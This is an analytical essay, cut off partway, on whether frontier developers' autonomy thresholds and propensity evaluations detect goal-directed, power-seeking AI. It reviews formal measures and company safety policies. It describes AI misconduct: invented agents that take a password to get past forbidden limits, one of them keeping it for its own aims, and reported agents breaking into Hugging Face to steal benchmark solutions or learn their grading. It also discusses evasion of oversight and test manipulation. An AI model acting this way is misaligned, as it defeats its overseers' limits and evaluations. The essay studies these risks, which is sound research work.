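# Do autonomy thresholds and propensity evaluations measure agency-based AI risk?

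## Sorting AI risk by what drives the system

Some researchers sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by the kind of harm, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, and others by who causes it. A more contested approach looks at what drives the system's behaviour, including whether it has goals, how persistently it pursues them, and whether it gathers power along the way. An agency-based risk category is a class of risk that depends on properties like these.

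Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly govern them by a different property, what the models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests such models, found twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which used capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, also has companies define risk tiers by capability, but it lets them add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. It is not obvious that measuring either capabilities or propensities can place a system in an agency-based category.

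### Misuse, accident and the misaligned agent

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that by 2019 most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people using AI unethically, for instance to make fake videos for political disruption. Accidents are cases where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The division lasted because the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Preventing misuse requires changing a malicious person's incentives or access, while preventing accidents requires more careful engineers and more reliable systems.

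Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division too narrow because it covers only the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They therefore added a structural perspective to examine how incentives and competition make harm likely, whoever controls the system.

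The old pair also uses "accident" for both a system that fails at what it is trying to do and a system that succeeds at something its designers did not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), separates the two. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Its other two risk areas are misuse and structural risks.

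This split is also practical, because the risks call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues list more capable models among the remedies for mistakes, but greater capability would make little sense as a remedy for misalignment, where the harm is not a mistake. For misalignment they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Misuse needs separate treatment too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make models easier to misuse.

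None of these boundaries is clean. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and leave things out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which they count as both misuse and misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a person designs or instructs a system to undermine human control. The two cases could look the same to an observer and differ only in what drives the system.

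### Why the last class needs dividing

Misalignment still covers a great deal, and most of it would not threaten a whole society. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, narrows it with three nested classes. The widest is unintended behaviour. Misaligned behaviour is the subset that arises from problems with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock shows unintended but not misaligned behaviour, because its objective was fine. Misaligned power-seeking is the subset of misaligned behaviour in which the system makes active efforts, unintended by its designers, to gain or keep power.

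Carlsmith also gives the example of a system that runs a power grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take the grid back. The distinction matters to Carlsmith because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist correction.

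Goal-directedness and planning explain why a system would seek power. More money, computing capacity or access helps with almost any objective, so a system that makes plans and understands this has a reason to acquire them, even if nobody built it to want power. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* also traces the usual arguments for catastrophic risk to goal-directed agency, with self-preservation and power-seeking following as sub-goals. Each step in this reasoning needs its own evidence. Carlsmith himself lists unclear concepts of agency and planning among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

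Other classifications divide the conditions for harm instead of the behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks loss of control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. It multiplies the scores for the three, so a low score on any one lowers the total. It places power-seeking under motive and autonomy under capability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses means, motive and opportunity to assess AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

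Autonomy and power-seeking thus sit in different columns. A high score for one is no evidence, by itself, of the other.

### Six terms that come apart

The example of a house-sitter shows how the main terms differ. The owners are away for a month and have left her in charge of the house, with a list of chores and a spare key.

| Term | Plain meaning | The house-sitter |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do at its best, with suitable prompting and tools | She can drive the owners' car |
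| Propensity | How likely a system is to act in a given way, in a given kind of situation, when it is able to | How often she would take the car for a private trip |
| Opportunity | The access, tools and permissions that let a system act on a capability or a propensity | The car keys hang by the door |
| Autonomy | The ability to carry out long tasks without human help, whoever's goals they serve | She can run the house for a month without phoning anyone |
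| Goal-directedness | The degree to which a system uses its capabilities towards a goal and adapts when circumstances change | A pipe bursts, and she finds a plumber instead of going on with the watering |
| Power-seeking | Acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs or permits | She has the house key copied before she hands it back |

Almost any combination is possible. A sitter who needs no help for a month may be careful not to misuse the car, and one who phones the owners daily may still copy the key. Taking the car keys away doesn't change a sitter's propensity to borrow the car, but it does keep anyone from finding out what it is.

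*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides what the table calls opportunity into affordances, the resources through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, its authorisation to use them. It advises policymakers to work on these external factors first, because researchers don't yet understand capabilities and propensities well enough. METR uses "opportunity" more broadly, to mean whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place.

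Goal-directedness is harder to assess because it is easily confused with being good at the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that many AI researchers have equated the two. On their account, a weak system that does everything it can towards a goal is fully goal-directed even if the result is poor, while a strong system that uses only part of its ability is not. They also regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for using unsafe means, whereas ordinary ethics calls for limited goal-directedness, in which the end does not justify every means.

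### Behaviour and internal organisation

Each of these categories can be defined by behaviour or by internal organisation. A behavioural definition would count a system as power-seeking if, over a stated range of situations, it acquires access that its task neither needs nor permits. An internal definition would require something inside the system to represent an outcome, predict which actions lead to it, and select actions on that basis.

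Testers can check the behavioural kind by building the situations and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The count holds only for situations like the ones they built, but other people can repeat it. Internal organisation is harder to test because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Carlsmith counts the game-playing program MuZero as a planner because it learns a model of its game and uses it to plan moves. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex, flexible strategies over long stretches, represents the long-term consequences of its moves. He adds that a language model might also plan while it produces text, without the text showing it.

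Everitt and colleagues ran into a small version of the problem in their own experiments. They treated the number of times a model re-measured a block as a sign of persistence. But language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, so a high count could reflect either deliberate effort or habit.

Predicting what an AI system will do in untested situations depends on some view of its internal organisation, even when the definition of agency avoids mentioning it. A habit from training may disappear in a new setting, whereas a planner that finds one route blocked can look for another. This internal difference would do no harm if the two systems acted alike everywhere, but nobody observes behaviour everywhere. Carlsmith goes some way towards the view that only behaviour matters, since he asks only that a system's workings be close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. White-box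 evidence, which comes from a model's internal activations and not from its outputs, may help here, but researchers first have to establish what a given pattern of activation represents.

Shah and colleagues' distinction between a mistake and misalignment has the same difficulty, since it depends on what the system knew. They use "know" broadly enough that an "instinctive" bias from training can count as knowledge. This widens the category of misalignment, but an observer still has to find out whether a harmful act came from such a bias or from ignorance.

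### Three invented systems

The following three systems are hypothetical. They are equally capable, so a test that brings out their best performance gives them the same score.

- System A carries out long tasks and stops at the limits people have stated.
- System B oversteps limits to finish its assigned task, but has no aim beyond that task.
- System C pursues an aim of its own across tasks and gathers resources for it.

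Suppose each of them spends a week moving a hospital's archive to new servers, with a fixed computing budget and an instruction to stay off the payroll machines. On the fifth day the budget runs out. A reports this and waits. B finds a password in a log file, uses the payroll machines to finish the archive, and has no further use for the password. C does the same but keeps the password and uses it in later assignments, for a purpose nobody gave C.

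All three systems are highly autonomous and work towards goals. The table's definition of power-seeking covers both B and C, since each takes access that its instructions forbid. Huang and colleagues describe power-seeking as a sub-goal that a system adopts to better achieve its assigned objective. That description fits B fairly well but barely fits C. Where B falls in Carlsmith's scheme depends on whether indifference to limits is a problem with its objectives, and he admits he has no rigorous way to settle such questions.

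Someone who reads only the fifth day's log will see the same stolen password from B and C. In another week, C might stop at the limit as A does, because getting caught would set it back more than the delay. The difference between B and C still matters for what to do next, because C's overreach carries over to later assignments, while B's ends with the current one, although a new assignment may set it off again.

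Investigators face this problem in real incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that they did so to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. A later essay, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, says they were trying to learn how the evaluation was grading them. Both accounts tie the break-in to the test the agents were taking, which resembles B more than C, but they disagree about its purpose. According to the essay, experts were also split, with many in AI safety seeing a failure of alignment and security practitioners seeing a company that had skipped basic precautions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" lay behind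 such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

Anyone who wants to classify a system before an incident needs to know whether autonomy thresholds or propensity evaluations can separate A, B and C. Autonomy thresholds are the levels of self-replication or research automation at which companies call for stronger safeguards. A threshold that measured only capability would have to treat the three alike, so whether thresholds can separate them depends on what companies' thresholds measure in practice. Propensity evaluations give a system the chance to misbehave without asking it to and record how often it does. C is the difficult case for these evaluations, since it can look like B one day and like A the next.

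## Defining goal-directedness and power-seeking so that they can be measured

A test can separate A, B and C only if researchers first decide what result would count against calling a system goal-directed or power-seeking. The explanation "it wanted to finish the archive" is not enough by itself, because an observer can fit it to almost any behaviour afterwards. Researchers have proposed better definitions, two of goal-directedness and one of power, that each replace the question of what a system wants with a number that can come out low.

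### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could work out a chess program's next move from the currents in the chip, or even from its code, but assuming that it will try to save its queen often gives the right move. People can take this stance without claiming anything about how the program works internally, and they have no reason to keep it if it predicts no better than guessing.

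*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Its running example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. MEG measures how much it helps, in predicting the mouse's moves, to assume that it is after the cheese.

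The observer first writes the suspected goal down as a utility function, which here gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to work out what behaviour that goal predicts. Predicting the best move every time would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole range of predictions, one for every level of success, and make each as random as it can be while still reaching that level. (This is the "maximum entropy" part. It keeps the observer from assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.) The score compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess:

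MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

d is the action the system takes, x is what it observes beforehand, and p(d | x) is the probability the prediction gives that action. There are n available actions, so a blind guess gives each a probability of 1/n. Σ sums over the system's decisions, E averages over its actual behaviour, and max picks the level of success whose prediction fits best.

For the mouse, the best prediction assigns the cheese side a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50 in natural logarithms, while a 50/50 prediction averages −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores zero.

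A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's record is an accident, whether the mouse approaches the cheese or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would distinguish avoidance from pursuit. More important for testing, doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for a goal that its actions cannot affect.

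They tried the measure on small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal square along a cliff edge while the wind sometimes pushes it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it, so doing well on a test made of easy tasks reveals little about a system's goals.

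When the goal is unknown, an observer can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. In the widened-goal experiment, this search gave a higher score than the goal the designers rewarded, which was to reach any goal square. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better.

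Nobody has yet used MEG to certify a large language model, partly for practical reasons. An observer has to be able to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, and the computation may become intractable in large environments. The result can also be uninformative, depending on what is measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes, because a system that always gives the same output for the same input is trivially "directed" at producing exactly that output.

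### Ability and effort

Two mice might both reach the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. One has a blocked nose, guesses the correct side four times in five and always follows its guess. The other can smell where the cheese is but goes the wrong way one time in five. If the observer records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went, both get a goal-directedness score of 0.19, although only the first is always trying to reach the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for behavioural measures in general, since a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

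Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to take ability out. They compare what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using all the resources and capabilities available to it:

GD = (R − R₀) / (Rmax − R₀)

R is the model's average result on the task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and Rmax is the best average result that the model's own capabilities allow. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than acting at random. A model that does worse than chance scores below 0. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated what the model could do.

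Rmax is hard to measure because it is how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, which can't be observed directly. Everitt and colleagues infer it by splitting a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one separately. Their tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about a tenth of the block's height.

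In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In the matching subtask, it only has to estimate one block's height, and the testers record its errors. They then simulate a model with those errors. Each round of the simulation takes the true heights from a real run, adds to each an error drawn from the subtask, picks the two blocks that look tallest, and calculates the tower's true height. The average over 10,000 rounds is Rmax. Picking two blocks at random gives R₀.

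A hypothetical comparison of two models shows what this achieves. Each model builds a tower from two of four blocks. Choosing the blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and choosing the two tallest gives 17 cm. Both models average 16.25 cm, so a leaderboard would rank them equal.

- The first model measures every block but estimates badly, even when estimating is its only job. The simulation shows that 16.25 cm is the best its errors allow, so its score is 1.25 / 1.25 = 1.
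- The second model estimates almost perfectly on the subtask, which puts its Rmax at 17 cm. In the full task it measures three blocks carefully, never gets round to the fourth, and stacks the best two of the three. Its score is 1.25 / 2, or about 0.63.

The other three tasks are harder. In Cognitive Effort, the model receives the blocks' heights and must split the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. The subtasks are coming up with arrangements, calculating the tower heights and picking the best arrangement. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, with a 20% chance that the environment replaces its action with a random one and a 20% chance that it inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The Combined task also leaves out the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

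Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so.

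Goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. On Plan and Execute, no model built the towers perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their subtask results implied they could. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly flawless when they only had to build a stated arrangement, but did no better than the others on the full task, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order mostly matched their willingness to rebuild a fallen tower of blocks. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting trait of the model.

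The gap could arise because models get worse as a conversation gets longer. The testers checked this by walking the Gemini models through all the subtasks in one long conversation, and the models generally still did better than on the undivided task. Encouragement closes only part of the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

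The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small subtasks. A model that made less effort on them would get too low an Rmax, and so too high a score. The method also needs tasks that split cleanly and models that can work out how the subtasks fit together. For three of the four tasks, the testers had to add a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. They left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The rankings are therefore dated, and they come from one toy world. The idea of dividing achievement by ability carries over to newer models if someone can find tasks that split as cleanly as stacking blocks.

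### Power as room to choose

A system can work hard towards a goal without gathering power, so power needs a separate definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Being tied to a chair reduces a person's power in this sense because it hinders most things they might want to do.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a map of situations called states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function states how good it is to be in each state. To find the power of a state, the observer imagines many different reward functions, works out how well a perfect agent could do from that state under each, and takes the average:

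POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less they count. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent's choices can't change it. E averages over the reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

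If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, since the agent is stuck with that state's reward. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move for good to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three such options, the power would be 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking, compared with another, if it leads on average to states with more power.

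Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose Pac-Man can end up caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and that the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Of the six possible orders, getting caught is best in two and staying alive is best in four, because two of the three outcomes require being alive. The theorem generalises this to any case where the outcomes reachable through one choice include a copy of all those reachable through the other. Being shut down is usually a dead end, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it under most reward functions.

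The paper includes a case where this fails, so it isn't true by definition. One action leads to a state with three lasting options, and another leads directly to a state with two of the same three. The first state has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, because whenever one of those two options is best, reaching it through the first state takes longer.

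The theorem applies to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. Trained models are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can observe only part of the environment. "Most reward functions" also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas engineers choose rewards deliberately and try to avoid bad ones. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

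Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents be perfect. They show that a decision procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, meaning roughly that for every setting that steers it to the outcome with few options, some rearrangement of that setting steers it to the outcomes with many. A weak learning algorithm may not be retargetable. For example, the algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. Better algorithms explore more and are easier to redirect, so Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training will produce more power-seeking.

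That is still a statement about most settings of a training process, so it does not establish what any one trained model will do. Turner and Tadepalli also point out that reward shapes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward afterwards. Propensity evaluations are meant to find out whether a particular model takes power when it can.

Power-seeking, as their theory defines it, is not evidence of goal-directedness. A procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random has no goal, but it ends up alive two-thirds of the time, so it counts among the decision-makers that "tend to seek power".

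Power can also rise with competence alone. A person could make a series of choices that ends with her buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that averages only over what an agent knows how to do. In their example, if rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can find three of the five final states would have a power of 3/4, and one that can find all five would have 5/6 without being given any extra access.

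### The observer's part in the score

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main argument is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will end its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all of these, and an observer can always add a condition to make another goal that fits. They argue that Dennett's intentional stance doesn't solve this problem, because it allows several descriptions of the same system to be right at once, so long as each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it.

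The choice of model matters as much as the choice of goal. The mouse with the blocked nose scored 0.19 when the observer's diagram ran straight from the cheese to the mouse's decision. If the observer adds the smell as a separate step in between, the same formula gives the same mouse the maximum of 0.69, because the mouse always makes the best choice it can given what it smells. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their definition of power. An observer who considers only reward functions that favour the dead end will find that the dead end has the most power.

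Rajcic and Søgaard add that these models assume a single agent in a world that does not respond to it. When two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious limit because AI agents work among people and other agents. Their example of a maze with no cheese is less convincing. They say aimless wandering there would count as pursuing cheese, but they concede in a footnote that MEG gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero.

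The best reply is that the scores depend on the observer but are not arbitrary. Speed can be measured even though it also depends on a frame of reference. Once the observer has fixed the goal, the variables and the diagram, the score depends only on the system's behaviour, and another laboratory can check it. Rival descriptions of a goal also tend to predict different behaviour in new situations. If the mouse might just be seeking something yellow, the observer can test this by putting a yellow sponge in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings.

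This reply is good enough for assigned goals, which a tester can write down in advance from the instructions. It is much weaker for hidden goals. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score may be misleadingly low if a system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, and they advise against treating a low score as proof that the system has no goal. Searching over unknown utility functions helps somewhat, but the search covers only the variables somebody chose to record.

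### What the definitions make of A, B and C

In any week when the hospital's computing budget lasts, A and B do the same work in the same way. They are equally capable, so if both make full use of their abilities, both score 1 on Everitt and colleagues' formula for goal-directedness. Respecting limits doesn't lower the score when no limit gets in the way, and nothing in the block-stacking tasks was off limits, so those tasks could not have separated A from B.

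In the week when the budget runs out, however, the result depends on what the tester counts as an available resource. Suppose the budget covers 80% of the archive, B and C finish the rest on the payroll machines, and acting at random moves nothing.

| Resources counted as available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted machines only | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Payroll machines as well | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

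Counting the payroll machines makes A look weakly goal-directed because it followed its instructions. Leaving them out gives B and C an impossible score. Under the formula's original interpretation, that score would suggest that the testers had misjudged the systems' capabilities. Here it would instead indicate overstepping, and a tester could use it to detect that. Neither choice distinguishes B from C, because the measure covers only the goal in the instructions. If C reserved some of its effort for its own aim, its score would drop below B's, and it would look the least goal-directed despite having the most worrying goal.

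An observer using MEG can include the limit in the goal. "A finished archive" predicts what B and C do on the fifth day but not what A does, while "as much of the archive as possible without touching payroll" predicts only A's behavior. Separating B from C is harder. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system's decisions can affect its goal only through some means, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the means as for pursuing the goal. If payroll access is the only way to finish, B will score at least as high for pursuing the access as for finishing the archive, and the observer couldn't tell from that week alone that B wanted the access only as a means.

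Turner and colleagues define power by what a state makes possible, regardless of why the system went there. As long as the password works, B has as much power as C, whether or not B has any use for the password. Even A may have almost as much, because the password is still in the log file, where A could take it later. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the two states give almost the same power to an agent that weights distant rewards heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Taking the password therefore adds much power only if the chance to take it might disappear, for example because somebody cleans up the logs.

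Their definition also leaves out permission. A's power would rise in the same way whether the hospital gave it a larger budget or it stole one. If power-seeking means taking more than the task needs or permits, a tester also needs a record of what the archive job required and what the hospital allowed. With that record, the tester would catch both B and C, but could tell them apart only in later assignments, when the archive job no longer explains any use of the password.

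## Reading what the autonomy thresholds say

Developers usually write an autonomy threshold as one long sentence containing several conditions. To find out whether a threshold could separate A, B and C, a reader can ask what kind of fact would make each condition true. Five kinds matter here: what a system can do, what people have used it for, how that use has affected the world, what the system has access to, and what it is disposed to do.

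Suppose the owners of the house want a neighbour to check on the sitter every day once she passes some threshold. They could pick any of these:

- She can drive the car (ability).
- She has driven the car this month (actual use).
- The car has done 200 miles since the owners left (effect on the world).
- She has the car keys (access).
- She takes the car for private trips when she gets the chance (disposition).

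Only the last is about whether she respects the owners' wishes. The other four could all be true of an honest sitter who drives to the shop for cat food.

The wording of a threshold usually shows what it measures. "Can" and "capacity for" refer to ability, "has been used" to actual use, and "propensity" to disposition. A more reliable check is to compare systems that have the same abilities, access and record of use but different dispositions. If replacing one with another never changes whether the threshold is met, disposition is not part of the threshold. Disposition may still matter later, when a company decides whether to accept the risk, but that is a separate decision with its own rules.

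### Anthropic's two thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third is titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which sounds like an agency-based category. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

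The first two conditions, reliance and access, describe the job people have given the system. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems widely used inside major AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. A, B and C would probably all fall below the threshold at the hospital, since a ruined archive does little to raise the risk of a global catastrophe. If an AI company used the same three systems to train and test its next models, all three might cross the threshold without any change in the systems themselves.

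The third condition includes the words "goal-directed", but they describe something a system must have the "capacity for". In terms of Everitt and colleagues' formula, the condition is closer to Rmax, the best result a system's abilities allow, than to the share of those abilities that the system uses. A weak but fully goal-directed system might not meet the condition.

Under the bracketed wording, an evaluator assumes that a person or an accident of training has directed the system toward sabotage, and then asks what it could do. The evaluator doesn't have to find out whether the system has such a goal, so A, which stops at every stated limit, counts exactly as much as C. Despite the title, a system can cross this threshold without being misaligned, and a misaligned system with no sensitive access can stay below it.

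It makes sense to define the threshold by ability because one success shows that a system has an ability, while no finite number of tests can show that it lacks a propensity. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Evidence about propensities is instead part of the argument that a developer should make once its systems have crossed the threshold. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make this argument, but does not promise to do so alone.

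The fourth threshold covers automated research and development in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

One way a model could meet the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that could do all the work at six times the cost would fall short, but a drop in the price of computing could bring it within the limit even if its abilities stayed the same.

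The other way to meet the threshold is by effect, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the previous rate, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. Yearly gains multiply. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

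Version 3.4 settled a hard case in this second route. Suppose a shortage of new computing capacity would have halved the usual pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at that pace. The tools would then have doubled the speed of research relative to having no tools. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the steady trend might continue. The threshold is supposed to catch the onset of AI dramatically speeding up its own improvement, and Anthropic admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". As it stands, the second route depends on the overall pace of progress, so hardware supply could determine whether the threshold is crossed even if a model's abilities and aims stayed the same.

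### Google's levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has two kinds of capability level. Critical capability levels mark the point where a model could pose a risk of severe harm without precautions, and tracked capability levels mark a lower point, where the harm could be significant but not severe. Google sets the critical levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow them.

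That method explains why the thresholds leave out dispositions. If the analysis is right, a model below the level can't follow the path to harm, whatever its dispositions, and a model above it may or may not follow that path. A threshold of this kind can therefore justify less concern about the models below it, but it doesn't justify calling the models above it dangerous agents, and Google doesn't claim that it does.

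The level closest to an agency-based category is a tracked one, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. It has four parts:

- "Instrumental reasoning abilities", meaning that the model can work out which intermediate steps would serve an end. All three hospital systems have these.
- Situational awareness, which Google defines as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is deployed.
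- Stealth, defined as the ability to get around basic oversight.
- A result clause. The first three must go far enough that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The first three parts are abilities, but the last depends partly on how much Google's tests can rule out. A model could therefore reach the level because it improved or because the argument that it was harmless stopped being convincing. None of the four parts requires the model to have an inclination to escape oversight, so A reaches the level along with B and C. Google's glossary defines the wider risk domain as one of research capabilities "or misaligned propensities", but the level that is supposed to detect the risk doesn't include propensities. Google considers them after a model has reached the level, when it can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely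 to have the propensities that serious harm would require.

The two critical levels in the same domain are about machine learning research. A model reaches "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Like Anthropic's ability clause, this one includes a cost condition. "Any team" presumably means every team, since automating one easy team's work would hardly justify the strict security that Google recommends at this level.

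"Acceleration level 1" is instead defined by a model's actual use and the effect of that use. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates as a result. If Google trained two identical models, used one in its research teams and left the other unused, only the first could reach the level. Google also expects any acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone". The level therefore classifies a change at a company to which a model contributed. Google can use it to confirm that AI has changed the pace of research only once the change is under way, which is one reason it also sets earlier "alert thresholds" for its critical levels.

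### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which have thresholds, and research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet given thresholds. A tracked category must meet five criteria. Testers must be able to measure the capability, and the harm it leads to must be plausible, severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified.

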